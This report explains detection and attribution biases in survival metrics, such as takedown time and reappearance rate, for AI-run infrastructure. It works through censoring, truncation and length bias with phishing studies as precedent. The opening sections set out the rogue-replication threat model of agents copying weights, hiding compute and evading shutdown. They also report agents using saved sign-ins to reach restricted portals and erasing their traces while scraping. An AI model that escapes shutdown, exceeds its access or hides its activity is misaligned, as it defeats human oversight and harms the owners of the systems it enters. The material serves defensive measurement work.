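# Detection bias and attribution errors in survival metrics for AI-run infrastructure

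## What takedown times and reappearance rates are meant to show

AI-run infrastructure consists of servers, online accounts, domains and web pages that an AI agent controls from moment to moment. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. People who defend networks can measure takedown time, which is how long such infrastructure stays up before somebody removes it, and reappearance rate, which is how often it comes back afterwards. Both are meant to show whether removal works, but they also depend on which pieces of infrastructure the defenders find, how long they keep watching, and whether an agent was really in control.

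The unit of counting is the *asset*, a single piece of infrastructure such as a rented server on which an agent runs its software, a cloud account that an agent uses to start and stop machines, or a page that an agent maintains on someone else's site (AI agents turned up on a German wiki in 2026). An asset is AI-run if an agent operates it, and authorship is a poor guide to that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, cites UK AI Security Institute research showing that signs of AI authorship on servers that offer tools to agents rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, but a tool that a coding agent wrote and a person now runs is still human-run. The label doesn't imply harm either. In the AI Village, a project that has kept frontier agents running in a shared environment for over a year, the agents built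 a public code repository as a contact point for other agents, and nobody has any reason to take it down.

A long lifetime means different things depending on whom the agent answers to. A human-directed agent works for someone who wants to keep its assets running. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations, and judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on detecting such operations (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). If a host removes one of the servers behind such a campaign, a person can pay for another.

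A more ordinary case is a developer's agent acting outside its task. One such agent, from OpenAI, got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began an inquiry in September 2026. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt that incident offline and ran five current models on it. In 14 of 15 sessions, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area. They did so in none of the 30 control sessions without the hazard. When such an agent leaves an asset running for a month, the most likely explanation is that nobody at the developer noticed.

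A self-sustaining rogue agent has no human operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent, or a small set of them, that can copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that its copies outlive the original task and run without anyone's authorisation. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that this kind of persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings, and that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by April the UK institute had found two models that could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though only against small, weakly defended networks. Breaking into a network also takes different skills from continuing to run afterwards.

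### Why defenders want these figures

Much of the interest in lifetimes comes from the argument about rogue replication. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, wrote about this threat in 2024. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites that work for the relevant capabilities: acquiring computing resources, copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers, and adapting to shutdown attempts.

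Those capabilities could lead to infrastructure that nobody can remove because running a model takes little hardware. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, but a single cluster of a few is enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. An operation could therefore spread over many small clusters, and ending it would require finding all of them, since one surviving copy can be used to restore the rest. If the clusters are hidden, shutting down the whole operation might be impractical even where removing any single cluster is easy. Barnett concludes, a little more narrowly, that shutdown "could prove extraordinarily difficult" for a system that can replicate and is also catastrophically dangerous. Other replicating systems might spread widely but be far from capable of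 large-scale harm.

If the argument is right, assets should last longer and operations should return sooner after a removal as agents get better at persisting. These measures are attractive because there are so few alternatives. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. A government could at least track takedown times and reappearance rates from one quarter to the next.

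However, the hidden assets matter most to the argument and are the least likely to appear in anyone's figures. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a rogue AI that survived a drastic shutdown of network equipment would probably not make itself known afterward. A quiet month after a takedown is therefore weak evidence that the operation has ended.

### Lifetime, survival and hazard

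A *takedown* is the removal or disabling of an asset by a host, domain registrar, service provider, site owner or authority. An asset's *lifetime* is the time from a stated start point to a stated end point. *Takedown time* is the lifetime of an asset that ended in a takedown. Assets can also end in other ways, such as through an unpaid bill. *Reappearance* is the return of an operation, on the same or a new asset, after a takedown removed its earlier one. Among operations that lost an asset to a takedown, the *reappearance rate* is the share that return within a fixed period, such as thirty days. The rate means little without that period, because it can only rise as observation continues.

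Write T for the lifetime of an asset. The *survival function* gives the share of assets still running at age t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 and can only fall. The *hazard* is the rate at which assets still running at a given age end at that age:

h(t) = the limit, as Δ shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ

The condition after the bar is the important part. The hazard at thirty days concerns only assets that reached thirty days, and the ones that are also under observation at that age form the *risk set*. Survival follows from the hazard, S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du), or, when somebody checks once a day and h₁, h₂ and so on are the daily chances of ending:

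S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

The *median lifetime* is the first age at which S(t) is one half or less.

Suppose that 100 servers start on the same day and that each day a tenth of those still running go down. After six days 53 remain and after seven 48, so the median lifetime is seven days. After ten days 35 remain. If hosts get faster at taking down the obvious cases, so that half the servers go on the first day and the rest at a tenth a day as before, the median drops to one day. But 19 servers are still up after ten days, more than half the earlier number. Someone worried about persistent agents cares mostly about those 19, and the median hardly reflects them. Where the data allow it, it is better to publish the whole survival curve than any single figure taken from it.

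### Censoring and truncation

Lifetime data are nearly always incomplete, in two ways that call for different remedies.

A case is *censored* when it is in the records but its value is only partly known. For example, if a server has been running for forty days when the study closes, we know only that its lifetime exceeds forty days. A good method can still use that information.

Suppose a researcher visits every flat in a student block each September and asks who lives there. She will never record a tenant who moved in one October and left the following June. This is called *truncation*. Such cases are missing altogether, and she can't tell from her records how many there were. A weekly scan for agent-run servers likewise misses a server that lasted two days between scans. A list compiled from takedown notices is truncated in the opposite way, because it leaves out everything that is still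 up.

Averaging only completed lifetimes tends to underestimate how long servers last, because it leaves out the servers still running. Scans that miss short-lived servers tend to make the estimate too long, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Why each figure is ambiguous

A falling takedown time is hard to interpret because the average leaves out servers that defenders never find. In an invented example, 100 agent-run servers operate each year. Sixty are conspicuous and last 2 days, and forty are well hidden and last 60 days, so the true average lifetime is 25.2 days in both years. In the first year, defenders eventually find all the conspicuous servers and half of the hidden ones, and report an average of 16.5 days for those 80 servers. In the second year, the hidden servers are better disguised and defenders find only four of them, so the reported average falls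 to 5.6 days.

The servers' lifetimes have not changed. The number of servers found has also fallen, from 80 to 64, which could be mistaken for further progress. Real progress can produce the same average. If defenders had still found twenty hidden servers but had cut their lifetimes from 60 days to 16.5, the reported average would also be 5.6 days. Distinguishing better defence from worse detection therefore requires some outside information about what the defenders missed.

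The reappearance rate has a similar problem, because a return is counted only if investigators link the new asset to the old operation. If 40 of 100 operations come back and investigators link half of them to their predecessors, the reported rate is 20%. If better tracing links three quarters of them, the rate rises to 30%, and the operations seem more persistent even though the same number came back. A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, since more operations may have given up or the returning ones may have been better disguised.

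It is also hard to define a return when an operator has many assets at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person. If the platform removes one agent and another from the same owner posts an hour later, it is not clear that anything has reappeared.

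### What data exist

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public dataset of self-sustaining rogue AI infrastructure with known lifetimes, but the record of AI agent incidents is growing. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Each is an event in which an agent took an action through a tool and caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. An event such as a database deletion has a date but no lifetime, so a survival curve can't be estimated from this kind of catalogue.

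Wang and colleagues checked each report against the most detailed source available, which gives an idea of how reliable the raw material is. They confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 only after a correction. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. The corrections usually concerned a number, a date or a model name. A lifetime is the difference between two dates, so a one-day error in either date makes a three-day lifetime wrong by a third. Attribution can also be hard. In one of the two contradicted records, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

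Better data will not become available without deliberate effort. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers lack an empirical basis for assessing the threat from offensive agents, and that almost no telemetry (automatically collected activity records) on agents exists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points to a structural cause, which is that no single platform on the open internet handles all interactions between agents, so nobody can observe the whole population or is responsible for monitoring it.

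### How far phishing and botnets can stand in

The closest evidence comes from older kinds of malicious infrastructure, such as phishing pages, which imitate login pages to collect passwords, and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under common control. Researchers have measured both for many years, often by checking the same addresses repeatedly. AI-run infrastructure uses similar types of assets, many of the same hosts and registrars remove them, and the operators have a motive to return. Studies of phishing and botnets also face the same measurement problems, including late discovery, assets still online when observation ends, and uncertain links between old and new assets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which discusses agents that keep running after the person who launched them has disengaged, also cites early malware and botnets as precedents because they looked marginal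 at first but had lasting effects.

The methods used to study phishing carry over to hidden compute better than the numbers do. A phishing page has to reach strangers to be useful, and any visitor might report it, whereas a cluster that only runs a model needs no visitors. Detection rates from phishing would therefore probably overstate how often defenders find hidden compute.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that botnets and worms run the same playbook on every infected machine, so a single patch or shared signature can stop them all at once. Agents that adapt at each step may not all fail together. They may also learn from a takedown. Removing one asset would then change the hazard for the next, and an older survival curve would describe behaviour that the agents have since dropped. Copying also makes reappearance harder to define. A phishing operator typically puts up a new page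 after losing the old one, but an agent could already have a second copy running, in which case the "return" would predate the takedown.

It is uncertain how much of this applies today, because most recorded incidents don't involve an agent hiding from anyone. Of the 72 cases with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined, 62 had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. Phishing is also an imperfect model for these agents, because phishing operators want to come back, whereas these agents return only if somebody restarts the job.

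## Start points, end points and lifetimes still in progress

To compare the lifetimes of phishing pages and agent-run servers, or of servers from one year and the next, researchers must measure them all between the same kinds of start and end events. Published takedown figures use different events. A lifetime may start when an operator creates the asset, when the asset is first active, when a defender detects it, or when a defender sends an abuse report to the host. It may end at the first outage, at the last observed activity, at the last outage, or when the provider closes the account.

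Take an invented server that an agent rents on day 0 and starts using on day 3. A defender detects it on day 12 and reports it on day 13. The host cuts it off on day 14, but the server is reachable again within hours through a second network address. The defender last sees activity on day 18, the host blocks the second address on day 20, and the account closes on day 27. The lifetime in days is then:

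| Clock starts at | First outage | Last activity seen | Last outage | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 14 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| First activity | 11 | 15 | 17 | 24 |
| Detection | 2 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Abuse report | 1 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

All sixteen figures are correct, but they measure different things. The one day from report to first outage is a fair measure of how fast the host responded. The 17 days from first activity to last outage measure how long the agent had to act. A clock that starts at detection leaves out the time before anyone noticed the server. If the defender had not found it until day 40, and everything afterwards had happened at the same pace, the detection row would be unchanged.

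Most published figures measure lifetimes from detection, probably because outsiders have no other start date. A cloud provider knows when a customer opened an account, but a researcher who scans the internet usually doesn't.

The choice of end point can make a takedown provider look faster than it is. Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company that sells takedowns, distinguishes the median times to first and last outage. Netcraft warns that the time to first outage can look fast while the attack is still live elsewhere or soon returns, and calls the time to last outage the more reliable measure of exposure. Of the two, however, the guide suggests a target only for the time to first outage, which is under 24 hours with cooperative hosts.

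### What three phishing studies timed

The best evidence on how much the choice of start and end points affects measured lifetimes comes from phishing. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) followed sites reported to PhishTank, a public list on which volunteers confirm suspected phishing pages. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) did something similar on a much larger scale, with addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked visits to phishing sites instead of checking whether the sites were up. The data came from working with a large financial company, whose logs recorded visits to fake copies of its website because many of the copies loaded images or scripts from the company's servers.

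| Study | What it followed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Follow-up limit | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | 1,707 ordinary phishing sites reported over eight weeks, two checks an hour | Report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | None stated; longest lifetime over six weeks | 58.38 hours | 20 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | 286,237 addresses over five months, one check every 30 minutes | APWG listing | Three failed checks in a row | None stated; longest lifetime 38.43 days | 54.04 hours | 5.46 hours |
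| Oest and colleagues | 404,628 addresses imitating one company over a year, from visitor logs | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | One week either side of listing, longer after repeat listings | 21 hours | Not given |

The median lifetimes of phishing sites in 2007 and 2025 differ by a factor of nearly four, even though the means of 58 and 54 hours are close. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes in their sample fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. With their fitted values, μ = 3.009 and σ = 1.468 for lifetimes in hours, the median is e^μ, or 20 hours, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 60 hours. The mean is three times the median because a minority of sites stay up for weeks. Of the 1,707 sites, 58% were gone within a day of being reported.

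A mean like this depends heavily on how long the researcher keeps watching. Suppose lifetimes follow the 2007 curve exactly, but the researcher stops watching each site after a week and averages only the sites that are gone by then. Leaving out the 7.5% or so of sites that outlast the week cuts the mean from 60 hours to 31, while the median falls only from 20 hours to 18.

In the 2025 data, the crawler may have stopped following most addresses after about a month. Lee and colleagues list the longest lifetime for each of the ten most imitated brands, and all eight brands with more than a thousand addresses have a maximum between 30 and 34 days. The maximum is 33 days for Facebook, with 77,525 addresses, and 30 days for the delivery company Evri, with 1,104. Because lifetimes are skewed, the longest of 77,525 would normally be well above the longest of 1,104. If the crawler did stop early,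 the true mean lifetime is higher than the reported one.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 54-hour mean. The crawler visited each address 9.58 times on average, which at one visit every half hour comes to 4.79 hours. Lee and colleagues also report a mean lifetime of 55.89 hours for the 18.41% of addresses detected by Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome and several other browsers, and 35.96 hours for the rest. The weighted mean of those two figures is about 40 hours. The median is probably the safer headline figure, though the visit count casts some doubt on it too.

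### How far the start and end rules move the result

Oest and colleagues timed several events in the same attacks, so their data show how the choice of start point alone changes the measured lifetime. On average, the first non-victim visit, which they take to be the attacker testing the page, came 9 hours 42 minutes before detection. The first victim arrived 8 hours 44 minutes before detection and the last one 12 hours 26 minutes after it. Measured to the last victim's visit, the average attack therefore lasted about 22 hours from the first non-victim visit, 21 hours from the first victim and 12 hours from detection. More than 60% of the victims visited before detection.

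Lee and colleagues acknowledge that victims may reach a site before the APWG lists it, but they call that period minimal, citing Oest and colleagues. The period averaged nearly nine hours for pages imitating one company, which isn't minimal next to a median lifetime of 5.46 hours. An average from one company's imitators shouldn't be added to every lifetime in the 2025 study, but the true median from first victim to removal could easily be double the published one.

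Starting the clock later can raise the mean lifetime, because sites that are already down by then are excluded. This exclusion is called left truncation. According to Lee and colleagues, about 84% of Google's detections came after the site was already down. The sites still up at detection lasted another 7.2 days on average, more than three times the mean of 2.25 days for all sites measured from APWG listing.

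The rule for declaring an asset dead matters too. The 2007 study kept testing sites for at least 48 hours after they timed out. The 2025 crawler counted a site as dead after three consecutive failures, or 90 minutes. Some tolerance was necessary because 42% of sites failed at least one check, but 9,164 addresses (3.2%) came back even after three consecutive failures. A server that an agent takes offline for two hours to reinstall its software would count as dead under the 2025 rule but alive under the 2007 one.

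Moore and Clayton also counted any substantial change to a page as its removal. That was reasonable in 2007, because the phishing pages they saw never changed until somebody took them down. It would fail for a page that an agent keeps editing, since the first edit would count as a takedown. More recent phishing sites do change. Lee and colleagues found sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times, with a median lifetime of about 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. They conclude that changing appearance helps a site survive. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a crawler that takes a picture every half hour needs at least 50 hours to record 100 changes, so sites with shorter lifetimes can't enter the group, however often they change.

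An operator can also fake a takedown. Oest and colleagues saw phishing sites that showed a domain suspension notice to suspected security scanners and the phishing page to victims. A defender who believed the notice would record a quick takedown of a site that was still collecting passwords. The opposite error can happen after a real takedown. Moore and Clayton point out that internet providers store the addresses of recently visited domains, so their customers can often reach a site through its cancelled domain for most of another day, as long as the machine hosting it is up.

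Finally, a lifetime measurement has to specify what ended. In 2007, one gang was pointing each of its domains at five hijacked machines at a time and switching to another five after a short while. The median lifetime was 20 hours for the machines' network addresses and 202 hours for the domains. The system looks no more durable than an ordinary phishing site if machines are counted, but the domains, which victims clicked on, lasted ten times as long. Oest and colleagues found a similar gap: when they grouped web addresses by domain, the average time from first to last victim rose from 21 hours to 13.55 days. Victims kept arriving at one domain for 259 days.

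The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took down 11,001 government-themed phishing campaigns in 2021. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year* gives their median availability as 14 hours, five hours shorter than in 2020. The campaigns comprised 49,228 addresses, or about four and a half each, so a campaign's measured lifetime is shorter if it ends when the first address goes down rather than the last. The overall median also depends on the mix of cases. In NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*, median availability is 1 hour for cryptocurrency investment scams and 25.5 hours for mail servers. If the scams made up a larger share of cases, the overall median would fall even if no host acted faster.

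### Assets that are still running

Suppose a defender follows ten agent-run servers from the day each one started. Hosts remove five of them, on days 1, 2, 2, 4 and 7. The other five are still running when the defender last sees them, on days 3, 5, 10, 10 and 10. These five lifetimes are right-censored, because the defender knows only that each is longer than the time observed.

If the defender drops the open cases, the median lifetime of the other five is 2 days, although three of the ten servers were still running on day 10. Another common shortcut is to treat each server as ending on the day it was last seen, which gives a median of 4.5 days. That is also too low, because it counts five servers as stopped when they were still running at the last sighting.

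Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. Their estimator uses each server for as long as it is under observation and no longer. At every age at which a removal occurs, count the servers in the risk set just beforehand, n, and the number removed, d. The fraction d/n estimates the hazard at that age, and the survival function is again a product, this time over all removal ages up to t:

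S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

| Day | At risk (n) | Removed (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.44 |

The server last seen on day 3 counts as at risk on days 1 and 2, then leaves the risk set without counting as a removal. n therefore falls from 9 to 6 between day 2 and day 4, although only two servers went down. S(t) first drops to one half or below on day 7, so the Kaplan-Meier median is 7 days, more than three times the figure from completed cases.

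The Kaplan-Meier curve can't give an estimate of the mean here, because it is still at 0.44 on day 10 and nobody knows what happens afterwards. The area under the curve up to day 10 is the restricted mean, the average time a server runs during its first ten days, which is 6.4 days. Restricted means from two studies are comparable as long as they use the same cut-off.

Ten servers is also a very small sample. Greenwood's formula, the usual approximation for the error of a Kaplan-Meier curve, gives a standard error for S(7) of S(7) × √(Σ d/(n(n − d))), or 0.17. A rough 95% interval for the share of servers surviving past day 7 is therefore 10% to 78%. A defender who reports only "median 7 days" makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

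The method relies on servers that drop out of sight being as likely to end soon as others of the same age. This is plausible for the three last seen on day 10 if the study simply ended then, but less obvious for the ones lost on days 3 and 5. If agents block the defender's scanner shortly before they abandon a server, the servers lost from sight will end sooner than the others, and the curve will be too high. The curve will be too low if the agents that block scanners are the ones that hide best.

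No test on these data can tell the two situations apart, but the defender can calculate how much the difference could change the median. The median would be 4 days if both lost servers went down as soon as they disappeared, and 7 days if both lasted beyond day 10. It is therefore between 4 and 7 days, and even 4 days is twice the figure from the completed cases alone.

### Checks that miss the moment, and unknown creation dates

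The removal dates so far have been exact, but a defender who checks once a week knows only that a server was up on one Monday and gone by the next. This is called interval-censoring. When checks are half an hour apart, interval-censoring hardly affects a median lifetime of 20 hours, but it can matter for shorter ones. In the 2025 study, phishing sites imitating the US Postal Service had a median lifetime of 1.76 hours, so a half-hour gap is more than a quarter of the lifetime being measured.

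Liu, Soska and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation*, faced this problem with hacked websites. Their event is the hacking of a site and not a takedown, but the censoring has the same form. A blacklist may discover a hacked site late, so the hacking happened somewhere in an interval, and a site that isn't on any blacklist is known only to have survived so far. They had 49,347 blacklisted sites of the first kind and 336,671 others, sampled from all .com domains, of the second. For takedowns, write L for the last age at which a server was seen running, R for the age at which a check found it gone, and C for the last observed age of a server that is still up. The probability of the whole dataset is then

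∏ [S(L) − S(R)] × ∏ S(C)

where the first product covers the servers that ended and the second covers those still running. Liu and colleagues maximised an expression like this under a model of how the hazard depends on a site's software. In 1976, Bruce Turnbull had shown how to maximise it without assuming any particular shape for S.

In a small example, a cloud provider knows when five agent-run accounts opened but checks them only occasionally. Counting days from each account's opening, two are gone at their first check, on day 4. One is running on day 2 and gone on day 6. Another is running on day 4 and gone on day 8. The last is still running on day 8. If the provider dates each ending to the check that discovered it, the median lifetime is 6 days. If it uses the last check at which the account was running, and counts the two accounts never seen running as 0, the median is 2 days.

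The first step is to find the periods in which endings could best explain the data, which here are days 2 to 4, days 4 to 6, and after day 8. The period before day 2 drops out because an ending between days 2 and 4 explains the two accounts gone by day 4 just as well, and can also explain the account that disappeared between days 2 and 6. Days 6 to 8 drop out in favour of days 4 to 6 for a similar reason.

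The second step is to share out the probability, starting with a third for each period. Four of the accounts fit only one period. The account that ended between days 2 and 6 could belong to either of the first two, so half of it goes to each. Adding up the accounts in each period and dividing by five gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With these values, days 2 to 4 are more likely than days 4 to 6, so the uncertain account now splits 0.625 to 0.375, and the totals become 0.525, 0.275 and 0.2. Repeating this until the values stop changing gives 0.533, 0.267 and 0.2.

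The estimated survival at day 4 is therefore 0.467, and the median lies somewhere between day 2 and day 4. The data can't place it more exactly, so a smooth curve drawn through that gap would be a guess. Turnbull's method also assumes that the checks are unrelated to the endings. This assumption fails if the provider looks at an account only after a complaint and complaints also lead to takedowns.

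The start date can be missing too. In *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023) studied how long a company with more than 300,000 employees should keep searching its records for each indicator of compromise, a trace of a known attack such as a domain or the fingerprint of a malicious file. They measured the time from an indicator's creation to its first sighting on the company's network. Their data has no creation dates before 9 September 2018. Of the 5,789 indicators with a sighting, 533 (they say around 10%) were created earlier but carry that date.

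For those 533, the recorded time to first sighting is too short by an unknown amount. The missing part is at the beginning, but the effect on the duration is the same as right-censoring, since the true value exceeds the recorded one. Tostes and colleagues therefore applied the Kaplan-Meier estimator. They also tried a cruder fix, treating each of these indicators as if it had been created 724 days (the length of their data) before its first sighting, and got a similar curve. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because either correction could only change the far end of the curve. The first sighting in the data is from 24 April 2019, so all 533 already had recorded gaps of at least 227 days.

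It isn't clear what the correction means for the company. Tostes and colleagues first argue that earlier creation dates make monitoring less rewarding and favour shorter searches, but then report that the best search time increases. Either could be true in principle, because with longer gaps more days of searching are wasted, but a short search also misses more sightings.

A column labelled "created" may not record when the asset was created. In the same data, it records when somebody published the indicator, and 530 indicators have a first sighting before that date because the company later found older traces of them in its logs. Agent-run infrastructure can lead to similar mistakes. If an agent takes over a server that a business set up in 2019, the server's creation date doesn't show how long the agent has been there.

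### Registers of completed takedowns

Of the roughly 14 million indicators on the company's list, only the 5,789 sighted by the end of the period have a time to first sighting. Their average of 83 days leaves out any indicator first sighted after the period ended. This is right truncation, and it is severe in any register that lists only completed takedowns.

Suppose that 100 agent-run servers start 90 days before a register is compiled and another 100 start 30 days before. In both groups, half the servers last 10 days and half last 60. The register contains all 100 of the older servers, with an average lifetime of 35 days. It contains only 50 of the newer ones, all of which lasted 10 days, because the others are still running. Takedowns seem to have become three and a half times faster and the number of servers started seems to have halved, although neither has changed. The same false change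 would appear in the most recent groups in every edition of the register.

Statisticians worked on this problem in the 1980s to study AIDS. Doctors could date the infection of people who caught the virus from a blood transfusion, but those people entered the data only when they developed AIDS. Someone infected a year before the analysis was included only if they fell ill within that year, so recent infections seemed to have short incubation periods. Stephen Lagakos and colleagues in 1988, and John Kalbfleisch and Jerald Lawless in 1989, estimated the incubation period from such data by analysing it in reverse time.

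A register of completed takedowns lacks the full risk set, so it can't give the ordinary hazard. It can answer the reverse question: of the assets that ended at age t or earlier, how many ended exactly at t? To make the comparison fair, only assets that started at least t days before the register's date may count, since a younger asset could not have been listed with a lifetime of t. Let m(t) be the number of listed assets that meet both conditions and d(t) the number that ended exactly at t. If F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the share of assets that have ended by age t, and t_max is the longest lifetime the register could contain, then

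F(t) / F(t_max) = ∏ (1 − d(s)/m(s)), over all lifetimes s longer than t

In the example, the only lifetime longer than 10 days is 60 days. Only the older group started at least 60 days earlier, so m(60) is 100 and d(60) is 50. The estimated share of lifetimes of 10 days or less is 1 − 50/100, or one half, which is correct. Simply counting the register would have given two thirds, because 100 of its 150 entries are 10-day servers.

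The correction recovers F(t) only as a fraction of F(t_max), as the left-hand side of the formula shows, so it describes only assets that end within the longest observable lifetime. If each group had another 100 servers that nobody ever took down, the register would be unchanged and the corrected median would still be 10 days, but the true median would be 60.

The correction also requires lifetimes to follow the same distribution in the old and new groups, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether takedowns have recently become faster, which is often the reason for compiling the register. Conditions in this field can change abruptly. Liu and colleagues found that in late 2011 attackers targeted sites running one version of the publishing software WordPress, then mostly ignored them. If hosts respond in similar bursts, a lifetime distribution estimated from last year's servers may not fit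 this year's. A defender can safely compare the early part of each group's history, such as the share of takedowns in the first 30 days that happened within 10, as long as every group is at least 30 days old.

A better remedy is to record each case and its start date when it opens, not only when it closes. Servers that are still running then appear in the data as censored, and Kaplan-Meier can use them. The example with the permanent servers starts with 400 open cases and has 100 removals on day 10, so S(10) is 0.75. The newer group leaves the risk set on day 30. On day 60, hosts remove 50 of the 150 older servers still running, which brings S(60) to 0.5 and the median to the correct 60 days.

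## How discovery decides which assets are counted

Opening a record as soon as a case begins only helps with assets that somebody has found, and some assets are much easier to find than others. Let p be an asset's chance of entering the data. If p were the same for every asset, the ones that defenders found would be a fair sample, and their average lifetime would be about right however few they were. In practice p usually varies with lifetime, and the average among the assets in the data is then

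E[pT] / E[p] = E[T] + Cov(p, T) / E[p]

Here E means the average over all assets, and the covariance Cov(p, T) is positive when defenders are more likely to find assets that last longer. The measured average is then too long, but it is too short when the longest-lived assets are the hardest to find. Both patterns can occur in the same dataset.

### Long lifetimes allow more time for discovery

Suppose agents start ten servers every day. Nine last 2 days and one lasts 60, so the average lifetime is 7.8 days. After a couple of months, 78 servers are running on any given day, 18 short-lived and 60 long-lived. A researcher lists all 78 and later learns each one's total lifetime. The average is (18 × 2 + 60 × 60) / 78, or 46.6 days. This is about six times the true average, even though the list included every server running that day.

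Statisticians call this *length bias*. A 60-day server is thirty times as likely as a 2-day server to be running on the day of the count, so p is proportional to T. The formula above then reduces to E[T²] / E[T], which is 363.6 / 7.8.

Measuring lifetimes from discovery still overstates them. On average, researchers find a server halfway through its life, so the time from discovery to the end averages 23.3 days, three times the true average lifetime. Length bias probably also helps explain why, in the 2025 phishing study by Lee and colleagues, sites still up when Google detected them went on to outlast the average.

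Most detection systems run continuously, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If defenders discover running servers at a constant rate of 5% a day, their chance of finding a server that runs for T days is 1 − e^(−0.05T), or 9.5% for a 2-day server and 95% for a 60-day one. The 60-day servers are 10% of all servers but 53% of those that defenders find, and the average lifetime of all the servers they find is 32.5 days.

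These figures assume that servers keep running after they are discovered. If hosts instead remove each server as soon as somebody finds it, the true average lifetime falls to 3.6 days, because the long-lived servers no longer reach day 60. The average takedown time is 9.3 days, so it still overstates the average lifetime by a factor of more than two.

### Assets that leave no record

In the example with ten servers a day, a weekly scan that spots every running server catches all the 60-day servers but only two sevenths of the 2-day ones. The average lifetime in its records is 18.2 days, while the true average is 7.8.

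Daily snapshots of internet domains miss any domain that appears and disappears between two snapshots. Security researchers rely heavily on these snapshots, which ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, shares for endings such as .com and .xyz. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) looked for the missing domains in the public logs of website certificates, which can reveal a new domain within minutes of its registration. Between November 2023 and January 2024, it found 6.8 million new names, of which 68,042, or about 1%, never appeared in a snapshot.

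That 1% could be too high or too low. Registration lookups failed for about a third of the 68,042 names. Nearly all of those names had existed before, so many may have been dead domains for which an issuer had reused an old ownership check. Excluding the failed lookups and some other names that turned out not to be new leaves 42,358 confirmed cases, or 0.6%. More than half of these were gone within six hours of registration. But the method misses any domain without a certificate. When Sommese and colleagues compared their results with the full records of one European country's registry, they had caught only a third of its short-lived domains.

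Leaving out 1% of new domains would barely change the average lifetime of all domains, but it could affect measured takedown times more. Sommese and colleagues think that most of the missing domains were fraudulent or malicious, and that registrars may have deleted them after noticing the abuse or a suspicious payment. If so, the daily snapshots miss the registrars' fastest takedowns, and takedown times calculated from the snapshots make registrars look slower than they are.

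An asset can also drop out of the data after people have seen it, if nobody keeps the record. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on a little-used German wiki in 2026. That wiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saves those of more than 100. The researchers could reconstruct most deleted pages from these edits, but a few are lost. Pages that held only very short edits probably didn't last long, so losing them should make the recorded lifetimes slightly too long.

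Deliberate erasure of records is harder to allow for. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, studied the activity of OpenAI agents on 55 websites between March and 20 September 2026. The company found evidence that the agents had erased records, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). If agents that erase their traces also tend to stay active longer, the remaining records will make agent activity look shorter than it was.

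### Conspicuous assets and hidden ones

Obvious assets attract complaints, and hosts remove them quickly. Suppose 100 conspicuous servers start every week and each is removed after 2 days. Another 10 start every week but are never found, and they keep running. The measured median lifetime stays at 2 days from the first week to the tenth. By the end of the tenth week, 100 hidden servers are running alongside about 29 conspicuous ones, so the defenders' figures omit more than three quarters of the running servers.

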